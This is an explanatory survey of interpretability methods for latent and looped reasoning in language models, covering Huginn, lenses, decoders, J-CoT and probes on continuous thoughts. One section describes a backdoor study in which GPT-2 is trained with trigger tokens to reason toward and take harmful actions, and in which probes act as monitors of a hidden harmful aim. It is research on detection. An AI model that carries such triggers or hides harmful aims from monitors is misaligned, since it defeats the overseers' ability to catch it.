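Coconut and CODI are trained on written solutions, which may be why researchers can read numbers in their thought vectors. CODI's vectors became much harder to read when researchers left that training out. Huginn is a useful comparison because it is the best-studied model that never learned to replace written steps with vectors. It is a language model with 3.5 billion parameters, which Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained to run some of its layers many times before predicting each token (*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, 2025).

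### A block of layers that runs many times

Huginn has only eight layers. Two opening layers turn the input text $x$ into vectors $e$. The next four layers form a block that updates a state $s$ repeatedly, and two closing layers, called the *coda*, convert the last state into a prediction $p$. With $P$, $R$ and $C$ for the three groups and $r$ for the number of repetitions,

$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}) \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, r, \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

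The starting state $s_0$ is random noise, and the block receives $e$ again at every repetition. With 32 repetitions, each token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. During pretraining, Geiping and colleagues randomly varied the number of repetitions $r$ around an average of 32 and trained the model only to predict the next token.

Each continuous thought in Coconut takes up a new position in the sequence, which later positions can attend to. Huginn's state stays at one position, and each repetition overwrites it, so the sequence doesn't get longer. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) calls this kind of reasoning vertical. Huginn then writes a token and normally starts the next position from fresh noise. Geiping and colleagues also tried starting it from the previous token's final state, which is closer to Coconut. This worked without extra training, and the states settled one or two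 repetitions sooner on average.

### Reading the state with and without the closing layers

In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the researchers looked for reasoning steps inside the loop. They used the logit lens and a modified version, the *coda lens*, which runs the two closing layers before multiplying by the output matrix:

$$\text{logit lens: } W\,\text{norm}(s) \qquad\qquad \text{coda lens: } W\,\text{norm}\big(C(\text{norm}(s))\big)$$

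Here norm rescales a vector to a standard size, as Huginn does before producing its output. The coda lens, applied after the block's fourth layer, gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that repetition.

The test problems combined three one-digit numbers, as in (9 + 8) × 2. The prompt included a system message and four examples so that Huginn would give only the answer. The loop ran 16 times, and the table shows the top five tokens for one problem after each layer of the last repetition.

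| Layer of the block | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 3, 1, answer, None | answer, answers, tru, clarification, spa |
| 2 | 5, 3, 6, unity, answer | answer, answers, Answer, answering, tru |
| 3 | 5, 3, unity, 6, 1 | 5, answer, 6, 7, 3 |
| 4 | inc, unity, friendships, igne, impulse | 6, 5, 1, 7, 2 |

At every repetition, the logit lens shows numbers after the first three layers and nonsense after the fourth, while the coda lens shows nearly the reverse. A researcher who used only the logit lens on the fourth layer would conclude that the state contains nothing about arithmetic, although the model's closing layers get the answer from it. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer differs because both the coda and the next repetition have to use its output.

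Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. They found that after enough repetitions, each of the four layers in Huginn's block settles on its own fixed point, a state that no longer changes from one repetition to the next. These fixed points can differ, so the state can change greatly between layers even after the computation has finished. Looking for progress therefore requires comparing the same layer across repetitions.

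### No clear order in the arithmetic

Lu and colleagues made that comparison, using the third layer for the logit lens and the fourth for the coda lens. For problems such as 2 × 3 + 1, they tracked the ranks of the intermediate result, 6, and the answer, 7, where rank 1 is the highest-scoring token. If the model calculated the intermediate result before the answer, 6 should approach rank 1 before 7 does.

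Huginn answered only 19 percent of the 2,000 problems correctly. From the problems it got right, Lu and colleagues kept 67 in which the intermediate result and the answer were different single digits. Both digits rose quickly in the first few repetitions, with the answer ahead. Lu and colleagues also mention that the two swapped places around the sixth repetition in most examples, which is hard to reconcile with the answer staying ahead throughout. They suggest that the model might be using the intermediate result to revise its answer, but they didn't test this.

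All four example answers in the prompt were single digits, so any digit should become more likely once the model recognizes the format. In the table, the last coda readout consists entirely of digits, and at most two of them can be the intermediate result and the answer. The rise of the intermediate result therefore isn't evidence that the model calculated it. The only baseline was the word "the". A digit that plays no part in the problem would have been a better one.

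The missing order isn't strong evidence against latent steps either. Four layers might do both operations in a single repetition. Lu and colleagues also read only the last position, where the model is about to answer, but the model could calculate 2 × 3 earlier, while processing the question. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) finds that standard language models do something similar when a question chains two facts. They tend to identify the linking entity at the words that describe it, which leaves only the second fact for the last position. Liang and Pan's direct-answer transformer also had its intermediate states at positions within the question.

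The coda lens is also biased toward the next token, because it converts a state into a prediction of that token. Huginn is about to write 7, so the closing layers may give 6 a low score even if the state contains it.

*Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour BlueDot Impact project, applies the coda lens to Huginn as it adds 732 and 359. For the third digit of the answer, 1091, the top token was 0 up to repetition 22 and 9 from repetition 23. Stopping after 16 repetitions would therefore have given a wrong answer. The loop improved the prediction, but the readout shows one guess replacing another, with no partial sum or carry in between.

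### What repetition adds to accuracy

Huginn's scores on GSM8K also suggest that the loop doesn't replace written reasoning. Lu and colleagues made the model answer immediately and varied the number of repetitions. Accuracy rose from 3.11 percent with four repetitions to 4.93 percent with 32, then didn't improve further with up to 256. They list 24.87 percent with written steps, or 38.13 percent if the scoring is lenient about the answer's format.

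When Huginn writes its steps, though, it needs repetition. Geiping and colleagues found that it scored 34.80 percent with 32 repetitions per token and zero with one, although it had rarely trained with so few. The loop seems to help Huginn work out the next token of a written solution, but not to let it answer without writing the solution out.

Huginn had little reason to learn to skip written steps. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, which has a fraction of Huginn's parameters, to answer immediately, and it scored 16.5 percent on the same benchmark. Huginn never had such fine-tuning, so its 4.93 percent shows how it responds when a prompt asks for an unusual kind of answer, not the limit of what a looped model could learn.

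### Answers that last only as long as the question

Researchers can read more from Huginn's states with a lens fitted to the model. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) used a lens that is a linear map based on the average effect of small changes in one state on a later state. Each map worked only for the one or two repetitions before the later state, so they fitted several.

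For "The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", Tokyo was the top token by the second or third repetition and could still be read with suitable maps near the end of the 16 repetitions. But Tokyo is the answer, and Wang and Reid don't report a readout for Japan, which would be the intermediate step. They did look for Italy in a question about the old currency of the boot-shaped country. It hardly appeared in any layer, and Huginn wrongly answered the euro. The model may therefore have skipped the intermediate step, but one wrong answer can't show what happens when it reasons correctly.

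Wang and Reid also found that the state alone doesn't store the answer. When they cut off the block's access to $e$ from repetition 8, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition, then to about 40,000, which is chance level. The cut might simply have disrupted the model, so a second experiment is more informative. They replaced $e$ partway through with the vectors for a question that differed by one word. In all 30 tests the model gave the new question's answer, even when they made the change at repetition 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two repetitions.

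The block therefore seems to recalculate its result continually from the question. That would make it a poor place to store a result for later use, such as the 30 in Carmen's puzzle problem, although it could recalculate the 30 when needed. An intermediate result might also last longer when the question stays the same, since the swap gave the block conflicting information.

To test whether the readable concepts affect the answer, Wang and Reid replaced one concept with another in questions whose answers depend on it. The answer changed accordingly in 13 percent of trials for Huginn and 42 percent for a standard Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. But Huginn answered only 44 percent of these questions correctly without the edit, so part of its low score may reflect a lack of ability. Their lens also can't detect information that the model holds but isn't currently using, because it is based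 on effects on later states.

### Orbits, sliders and fixed points

Geiping and colleagues plotted the path of the state using principal component analysis, without trying to translate it into words. At many tokens, the state settled on a fixed point. At others, it went round in an *orbit* or moved steadily in one direction, which they called a *slider*. One orbit appeared at the token "3" in a question about Claire, who eats a three-egg omelet every morning. The same patterns appeared when the state started from different random noise, so they depend on the text.

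Geiping and colleagues proposed that the model might use orbits for arithmetic, because some transformers trained on arithmetic use periodic patterns, and that it could use a slider to count repetitions. They didn't alter an orbit to see whether the answer changed.

Blayney and colleagues later measured how common these patterns are. They ran 128 repetitions on the GSM8K test questions and classified the path at every token.

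| Text before the question | Tokens that don't reach a fixed point (%) | Questions with at least one such token (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Geiping and colleagues' long description of a careful assistant | 0.14 | 2.81 |
| The same length in padding tokens | 0.05 | 0.83 |
| None | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| One sentence about mathematical reasoning | 0.01 | 0.45 |

More than 97 percent of questions had no orbit or slider, even with the long description that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots, so Huginn can't generally need these patterns for school arithmetic. The exact rates depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye. The method would miss small orbits because it counted a path as a fixed point if its cosine similarity to the final state was at least 0.95 in nine out of ten repetitions.

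It is also unclear what the large orbits do. *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026) points out that they could support a calculation or be leftover oscillations that fade slowly after the useful work is done. The frequent fixed points are more informative, because a state that has stopped changing can't be producing further steps. Blayney and colleagues found that linear probes for the answers to science questions improved for about ten repetitions and then leveled off.

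### Does readability come from written steps?

Researchers have recovered known solutions for 65 to 93 percent of the correct answers from Coconut and CODI models, but nothing comparable from Huginn. Written solutions in the training data do not explain this difference, because Huginn was trained on them too. Its pretraining data was weighted heavily toward mathematics and code, and included GSM8K itself along with MetaMathQA and OpenMathInstruct, two large collections of worked problems.

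CODI's states seem to stay readable because the same weights also learn to write solutions. Huginn's block also learned to write solutions, but it was not trained to reach the answer once they were removed. The missing steps may therefore have less to do with how Huginn represents its reasoning than with whether it does several steps of reasoning at all before an immediate answer. Its 4.93 percent on GSM8K suggests that it seldom does so successfully.

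A much smaller model avoids the problem of worked solutions in the training text. In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) trained a looped transformer with 30 million parameters on 2,000 invented facts and no human language. Questions required chaining up to ten facts. The right answer typically reached the top rank at the first repetition when a question needed one fact and at the fourth when it needed ten. Yet the intermediate entities never became readable through the model's vocabulary. The model can't have been handling one fact per repetition, since four repetitions of a four-layer block were enough for ten facts. It may have combined several facts at once, or held the intermediate entities in a form that the output matrix doesn't decode.

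Other models have readable intermediate steps without being trained to replace written ones. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that looped transformers that answer two-fact questions directly often make the linking entity decodable after the first loop. Feeding that entity's ordinary embedding into the next loop greatly improved performance on unfamiliar questions, so the decoded entity was useful to the model. Wang and Reid found a similar pattern in Ouro, a looped language model trained to predict the next token after every loop. On a version of the boot question, Italy became readable in the second of Ouro's four loops.

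Training on written steps is therefore not the only way to get readable vectors. Ouro's states have to produce sensible words at the end of each loop, which may be enough to keep them close to the vocabulary. To isolate the effect of written steps, researchers could fine-tune two copies of Huginn to answer arithmetic problems directly. The first would train on written steps that are gradually removed, and the second on questions and answers alone. If both learned to solve the problems but only the first had readable intermediate results, the written steps would be the likely cause.

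## Decoders and classifiers built for continuous thoughts

Training on written steps may make thoughts easier to read, but a training method could also aim for readable thoughts directly. *SIM-CoT* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained Coconut and CODI models together with a decoder, a second network that has to write out the reasoning step each thought stands for. Other researchers have given every word its own direction in the model's middle layers or trained classifiers that label a thought without translating it.

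### A decoder trained with the model

Wei and colleagues' main goal was to stop Coconut from failing when its thoughts had to replace more written steps, not to make the thoughts readable. With GPT-2 on GSM8k-Aug, accuracy generally rose as the number of replaced steps increased from one to four. At five, training became unstable, and accuracy fell as low as 12.5 percent. In the failed model, the thoughts had become nearly identical, and the logit lens showed mostly numbers and almost no operators.

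| Model with five replaced steps | Average distance between thoughts | Average distance from the center of the word embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Normal Coconut | 28.34 | 28.34 |
| Failed Coconut | 4.21 | 39.39 |
| Coconut with SIM-CoT | 32.81 | 29.80 |

The proposed cure was to give every thought its own target. During training, the decoder receives the $k$-th thought $z_k$ and has to produce the words $y_{k,1}, y_{k,2}, \dots$ of the $k$-th step in the gold trace:

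$$L_{\text{step}} = -\sum_k \sum_t \log p_{\text{decoder}}(y_{k,t} \mid z_k, y_{k,<t}), \qquad L = \lambda_{\text{step}} L_{\text{step}} + \lambda_{\text{answer}} L_{\text{answer}}$$

The decoder has the same architecture as the model, but it receives neither the question nor the other thoughts. Training backpropagates the error in the decoder's text through $z_k$ into the model, so the model learns to produce thoughts that the decoder can translate. At test time the model runs without the decoder, so it is as fast as an ordinary Coconut model. A researcher can reattach the decoder to read the thoughts.

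In the watermelon problem, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe's logit lens had found 36, 84 and 63, SIM-CoT's decoder turned the thoughts into whole equations: 0.3 × 120 = 36, then 120 − 36 = 84, then ¾ × 84 = 63, then 84 − 63 = 21. The equations include the operators, which the logit lens rarely shows. Once a model has reached the answer, its remaining thoughts repeat it, and Wei and colleagues leave these repeats out of their illustrations.

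The extra loss also raised accuracy on GSM8k-Aug, shown here in percent:

| Base model | Method | Without the decoder loss | With it | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Coconut | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

Coconut gained far more than CODI, which makes sense because CODI already learns to write solutions throughout its training. The decoder loss also trains the model's weights, so the gain doesn't show that the fed-back vectors became more useful. Comparison with a pause-token model trained with the same decoder would separate the two effects.

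Greater distance between thoughts doesn't prove that their content is better. Random vectors are also far apart, and Aswal and colleagues found that Coconut on Llama depended on its arithmetic thoughts even though they were nearly identical.

### Does the decoder find the step or put it there?

SIM-CoT's decoder can translate continuous thoughts into reasoning steps largely because its loss trains the model to store the gold step in the vector. A successful translation therefore shows that the training worked, but not how a Coconut model would have reasoned without that loss. Finding out would require training a decoder on the thoughts of a finished Coconut model while keeping the model's weights fixed.

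Even then, the decoder could do part of the reasoning itself. It writes one token at a time and has learned arithmetic from hundreds of thousands of equations. If a thought contains only 0.3, 120 and a multiplication sign, the decoder can write "0.3 × 120 =" and then work out 36. The decoded equation would look the same if the thought had already contained 36. The logit lens can't do this arithmetic, so finding 36 with it is better evidence that the vector contains the result.

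With CODI on Llama-3.2-1B, a decoder of the same size raised accuracy from 52.7 to 56.1 percent, while decoders with 3 and 8 billion parameters lowered it to 50.4 and 50.0 percent. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger decoders were harder to train or that their internal representations fit the small model poorly. Another possible reason is that a larger decoder could fill in more of the missing content itself, which might reduce the pressure on the model to store it.

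*What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026) compares a model's answers with a decoder's solutions from the same continuous thoughts. The method compresses written solutions into blocks of eight vectors, then trains a model to produce such a block from the question by gradually refining random noise. The model answers after reading the question and the block, and a separate decoder turns the block into a written solution. In the default setup, the model was right on 47.1 percent of GSM8K problems and the decoder on 53.2 percent, so on at least six percent of problems the decoder's solution reached the right answer when the model did not. Ouali and colleagues explain that a decoder can turn an inexact thought into a well-formed solution, which hides errors that still affect the model.

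SIM-CoT's loss doesn't force the model to use the step it stores. One term rewards thoughts that can be decoded into a step and the other rewards correct answers, so the model could store the step in one part of the vector and calculate the answer from another. A researcher could test for this by editing a thought until it decodes to 0.3 × 130 = 39 and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

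Agreement between the decoded text and the answer is a much weaker test. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) describes a model that answers questions about images and decodes its own thoughts without a separate decoder. GPT-4o rated how well the decoded thoughts matched the model's final answer, from 0 to 1. The average was about 0.5 for correct answers and 0.26 for wrong ones, which the paper presents as evidence that the text reflects genuine reasoning. But a justification made up afterwards would also match the answer. If anything, faithful text should match wrong answers as well as it matches correct ones, because it would describe the mistaken reasoning that led to them.

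### A direction for every word

A trained decoder can add content that isn't in the vector, while the logit lens often fails below the top layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, a readout that avoids both problems. It measures how small changes at one layer affect the model's later outputs, without learning from labeled reasoning steps.

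Let $h_{l,t}$ be the hidden state at layer $l$ and position $t$. A small change to it shifts the top-layer state $h_{\text{top},t'}$ at the same position and at later ones. The table of these shifts, one entry for each pair of input and output numbers, is called a Jacobian matrix. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over many positions in 1,000 ordinary texts:

$$J_l = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{top},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}} \ \text{ for } t' \ge t, \qquad \text{lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\big(W\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

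Each row of $WJ_l$ corresponds to one vocabulary word and is the direction at layer $l$ that, on average, most increases the model's tendency to write that word now or later.

Suppose the toy model with three words has a middle layer, and the layers above it on average swap the two numbers of a vector. The table shows how the two lenses score the middle-layer state (1, 2) without normalization.

| Word | Direction at the top | Direction at the middle layer | Logit-lens score | J-lens score |
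|---|---|---|---|---|
| terpus | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| dumpus | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| lempus | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The logit lens outputs dumpus because it uses the top layer's directions, while the J-lens outputs terpus, which the state will become after the swap.

The averaging is essential because a state's effect in any single text reflects both a general tendency to bring up a word and how the model is using it there. Averaging over many texts keeps the general tendency. Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens, which is trained to match the model's final prediction, tends to show the output rather than the intermediate concepts.

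Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, an ordinary language model that doesn't feed its vectors back in as input. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8, and "spider" is readable in the middle layers although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions in the hidden states, leaving everything else unchanged, the answer became 6. On 50 questions of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time.

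A further experiment tested whether the "spider" direction worked only because it already contained some of the answer 8. It swapped the directions for the answers at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the concept before it has worked out the answer.

The J-lens gives the same readout as the logit lens on a Coconut thought, because the thought is a top-layer state. In an ordinary text run, such a state determines the prediction at its own position, but no later position can attend to it, so $J_l$ at the top layer is a multiple of the identity matrix. To learn something new, researchers would have to read the middle layers during a latent step or, as Wang and Reid did with Huginn, calculate the Jacobian from latent runs, in which the thought does affect later computation.

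The J-lens also assumes that effects are linear, which is accurate only for small changes. Its basic version has no directions for concepts that take several tokens. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the J-lens mathematically and concluded that its readouts mainly predict a few concepts the model may express soon. The J-lens might therefore miss an intermediate result that the model never comes close to writing.

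### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model can hold a readable concept without using it for the task. They gave Claude different tasks on Spanish passages that never named the language. "Spanish" was readable about equally often in all the tasks. They then replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one.

| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
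|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | fluent Spanish | fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches languages (a French sentence was inserted) | yes | yes |

The same pattern held across eight passages. The direction affected the answer when the model named the language or reasoned about it, but not when it only wrote Spanish or detected a foreign sentence. A readout alone would have suggested that the model used the direction in all four tasks. For continuous thoughts, then, a swap that changes the answer to one type of question doesn't establish that the same direction matters for another.

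In a second experiment, by contrast, Claude continued a text whose lines all had about the same width. It broke lines in roughly the right place, so it must have been tracking the number of characters. But no number was readable, and swapping the directions that represent numbers didn't move the line breaks. When Claude was asked for the width of a line, it answered 46, numbers became readable, and the swap changed the answer to 65. A model may therefore be tracking something even when the readout from a continuous thought is empty.

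The readable part of a hidden state is also small. Gurnee and colleagues approximated each state as a sum of at most 25 word directions, which never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variation among states. This part still had a large effect on reasoning. They built vectors for intermediate concepts such as "China" without using the lens, then split each into a part made of word directions and a remainder. Swapping the word-direction part changed the answer as expected on 61 percent of questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28 percent, and on 6 percent when they kept the word directions from changing in later layers.

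### J-CoT: passing on only the coefficients

*J-CoT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds a reasoning method around the word directions instead of using them to read thoughts afterward. A J-CoT model passes on a *J-thought*, which is a list of coefficients, one for each word in the vocabulary, with most set to zero. It doesn't pass on the rest of the hidden state.

The main version uses Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, and adds eight extra positions after the question, called carriers. Each cycle has three steps:

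1. To read the previous J-thought, the model multiplies each word's coefficient by that word's direction at layer 12, adds up the results, and adds the sum to the carrier's state.
2. Layers 13 to 28 process the carriers as usual. They can attend to the question and to each other.
3. To write the next J-thought, the model approximates each carrier's state at layer 28 as a sum of that layer's word directions.

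With the word directions at layer $l$ as the columns of $D_l$, the third step finds the coefficients

$$a = \underset{a \ge 0}{\arg\min}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - D_{28}\,a \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert a \rVert_1 + \tfrac{\lambda_2}{2}\lVert a \rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes a poor match with the state $h$. The second, which sums the coefficients, pushes most of them to zero, and the third keeps the solution stable when several directions are similar.

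Suppose that at layer 28 the direction for terpus is (1, 0) and the direction for dumpus is (0, 1), while at layer 12 they are swapped. With the paper's settings of $\lambda_1 = 0.05$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.001$, the layer 28 state (2, 1) gives about 1.95 for terpus and 0.95 for dumpus. The next cycle rebuilds this mixture with layer 12's directions, as (0.95, 1.95). Matching directions by word label thus converts a late layer's state into one that an early layer can process, without training a translation between the layers.

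The model stops when the coefficients barely change, or after eight cycles, and then writes its answer while it can still attend to the last J-thought. Wu and colleagues kept the language model fixed and tested two versions, one without further training and one in which they trained the carriers' embeddings and a gate that controls how strongly the J-thought enters. The table shows scores in percent, averaged over eight tests of mathematics, science and coding.

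| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Coconut | 45.0 |
| Written steps | 45.8 |
| CODI | 46.5 |
| Coconut with SIM-CoT | 47.5 |
| J-CoT, untrained | 47.9 |
| J-CoT, trained | 50.2 |

The untrained version's lead over SIM-CoT is smaller than the variation between runs, but matching SIM-CoT without any training in latent reasoning is still notable. The models with written steps were limited to a compute budget that matched that of the latent methods, so they might score higher with longer solutions.

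On a different set of four tests, the full method averaged 53.9 percent. The average fell to 49.5 percent when the model no longer read the previous J-thought, so passing on the coefficients added 4.4 points, and most of the accuracy didn't depend on it.

On ProsQA, Wu and colleagues' model scored 88.8 percent with J-thoughts, 84.0 percent when it passed on the whole hidden state, and 79.0 percent when it passed on a written step. Passing on the whole state kept wrong paths active for longer. This may be because the sparse coefficients in J-thoughts filter out weak candidates, but the accuracy scores don't show which nodes the coefficients represent. Other pretrained models can solve ProsQA without any thoughts, so this test in particular needs a version with reading switched off.

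### A list of words is not an explanation

J-thoughts have one advantage over Coconut's thoughts for interpretability. A researcher who has all of a J-thought's coefficients has everything that one cycle passes to the next, whereas a top-ten list from the logit lens leaves out most of what a Coconut vector contains.

A J-thought can be hard to interpret even when it carries the complete message. Wu and colleagues stress that it is neither a sequence of words nor a decoded explanation. In Tom's problem, a carrier with high coefficients for terpus and brimpus might mean that every terpus is a brimpus, that the model is choosing between the two, or that it has just ruled both out, because the list has no grammar to distinguish these cases. In Carmen's puzzle problem, coefficients for 30 and 40 wouldn't show whether the model is about to add them.

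The labels are also uncertain. They come from average effects on ordinary text, and the model may use the same direction differently during a calculation. Qwen3-8B has more than 150,000 word directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, so many different combinations of words add up to nearly the same vector. The penalty terms select one of these combinations, and a different penalty could give the same state different labels. The exact size of a coefficient can also carry information that its label doesn't capture.

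The coefficients record only the results of each cycle. Layers 13 to 28 carry out the reasoning that produces them, using full hidden states, and can attend to the question. To test whether the labels describe what the model does, researchers could swap two coefficients between cycles and check whether the answer changes in the way the labels imply. Gurnee and colleagues did this kind of test with "spider" and "ant".

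### Classifiers for a harmful aim

A safety monitor may not need to translate continuous thoughts if it can recognize that something is wrong. In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) tested this on a GPT-2 trained with Coconut's curriculum on short stories about moral choices. The training included two trigger tokens. When only the first was present, the training solutions reasoned about deception and harm but still ended in a decent action. When both were present, the harmful reasoning led to a harmful action. The second trigger alone changed nothing.

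This design lets researchers label thoughts without reading them. A thought counts as harmful if adding the second trigger would lead to a harmful action. After training, the model chose harmful actions 87.6 percent of the time with both triggers and less than 10 percent of the time otherwise.

Ramjee then trained linear probes to distinguish runs with both triggers from runs with only the second. He tested them on runs with only the first trigger and runs with none, where the model's actions look almost the same. The probe for the first thought was right about 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy fell with each later thought, to 58 percent at the sixth. Ramjee interprets this as the model planning something harmful early and then suppressing it.

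However, the two groups differ only in the first trigger, in both training and testing. A probe that detected only traces of that token would do just as well, and its accuracy would also fall if those traces faded over the six thoughts. Adding a trigger that has no effect on the reasoning would test this. If the probe flagged it too, the probe would be detecting triggers rather than harmful aims. Ramjee also cautions that a harmful aim that arises without deliberate training might look different, and that the results may not carry over to larger models.

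### Classifiers for correct reasoning

Correctness has been much harder to detect. In *Towards Inference-time Scaling for Continuous Space Reasoning*, Wang, Vu and colleagues (2025) wanted a classifier that could choose the best of several attempts at a GSM8k problem. To vary the thoughts between attempts, they applied dropout during the latent steps, randomly switching off parts of the network. A single attempt by their GPT-2 was right on 31.1 percent of problems, and at least one of 16 attempts was right on 42.6 percent, so a perfect classifier could have raised accuracy by 11.5 percentage points.

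Wang and colleagues had the model continue from each thought ten times and labeled the thought correct if any continuation reached the right answer. They then trained a copy of the Coconut model to predict these labels. Choosing among 16 attempts with this classifier gave 33.4 percent accuracy, compared with 32.2 percent for taking the most common answer. On test problems, 42 percent of the thoughts the classifier accepted were correct, compared with 28 percent of all thoughts, which is better than chance but too unreliable to be of much use.

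They also looked for simpler signs of correctness. Correct and incorrect thoughts were almost equally spread out and equally sparse, and the two kinds were completely mixed in a two-dimensional map. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Coconut's training, which never requires correct and incorrect thoughts to look different. But whether a thought is correct also depends on the question. A thought containing 30 is right for the problem about Carmen's crosswords and wrong for many others, so one wouldn't expect correct thoughts to form a separate group.

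The classifier's poor performance is more informative, because the classifier could also read the question. Still, it was a copy of a model that fails on two-thirds of these problems, and recognizing a wrong step may require the same skill as avoiding it. A stronger model can check written reasoning, but continuous thoughts are specific to the model that produced them, so Wang and colleagues had to build the classifier from that model.

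Part of the difficulty may come from the training method. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) also describes a scoring model for thoughts and reports poor results from scoring each candidate in isolation. The paper attributes this to the lack of comparison with other thoughts at the same step.

Translating the thoughts first may therefore work better on simple arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe extracted a verified solution much less often when their models answered wrongly, and a stronger model or a person can check a decoded equation against the question.
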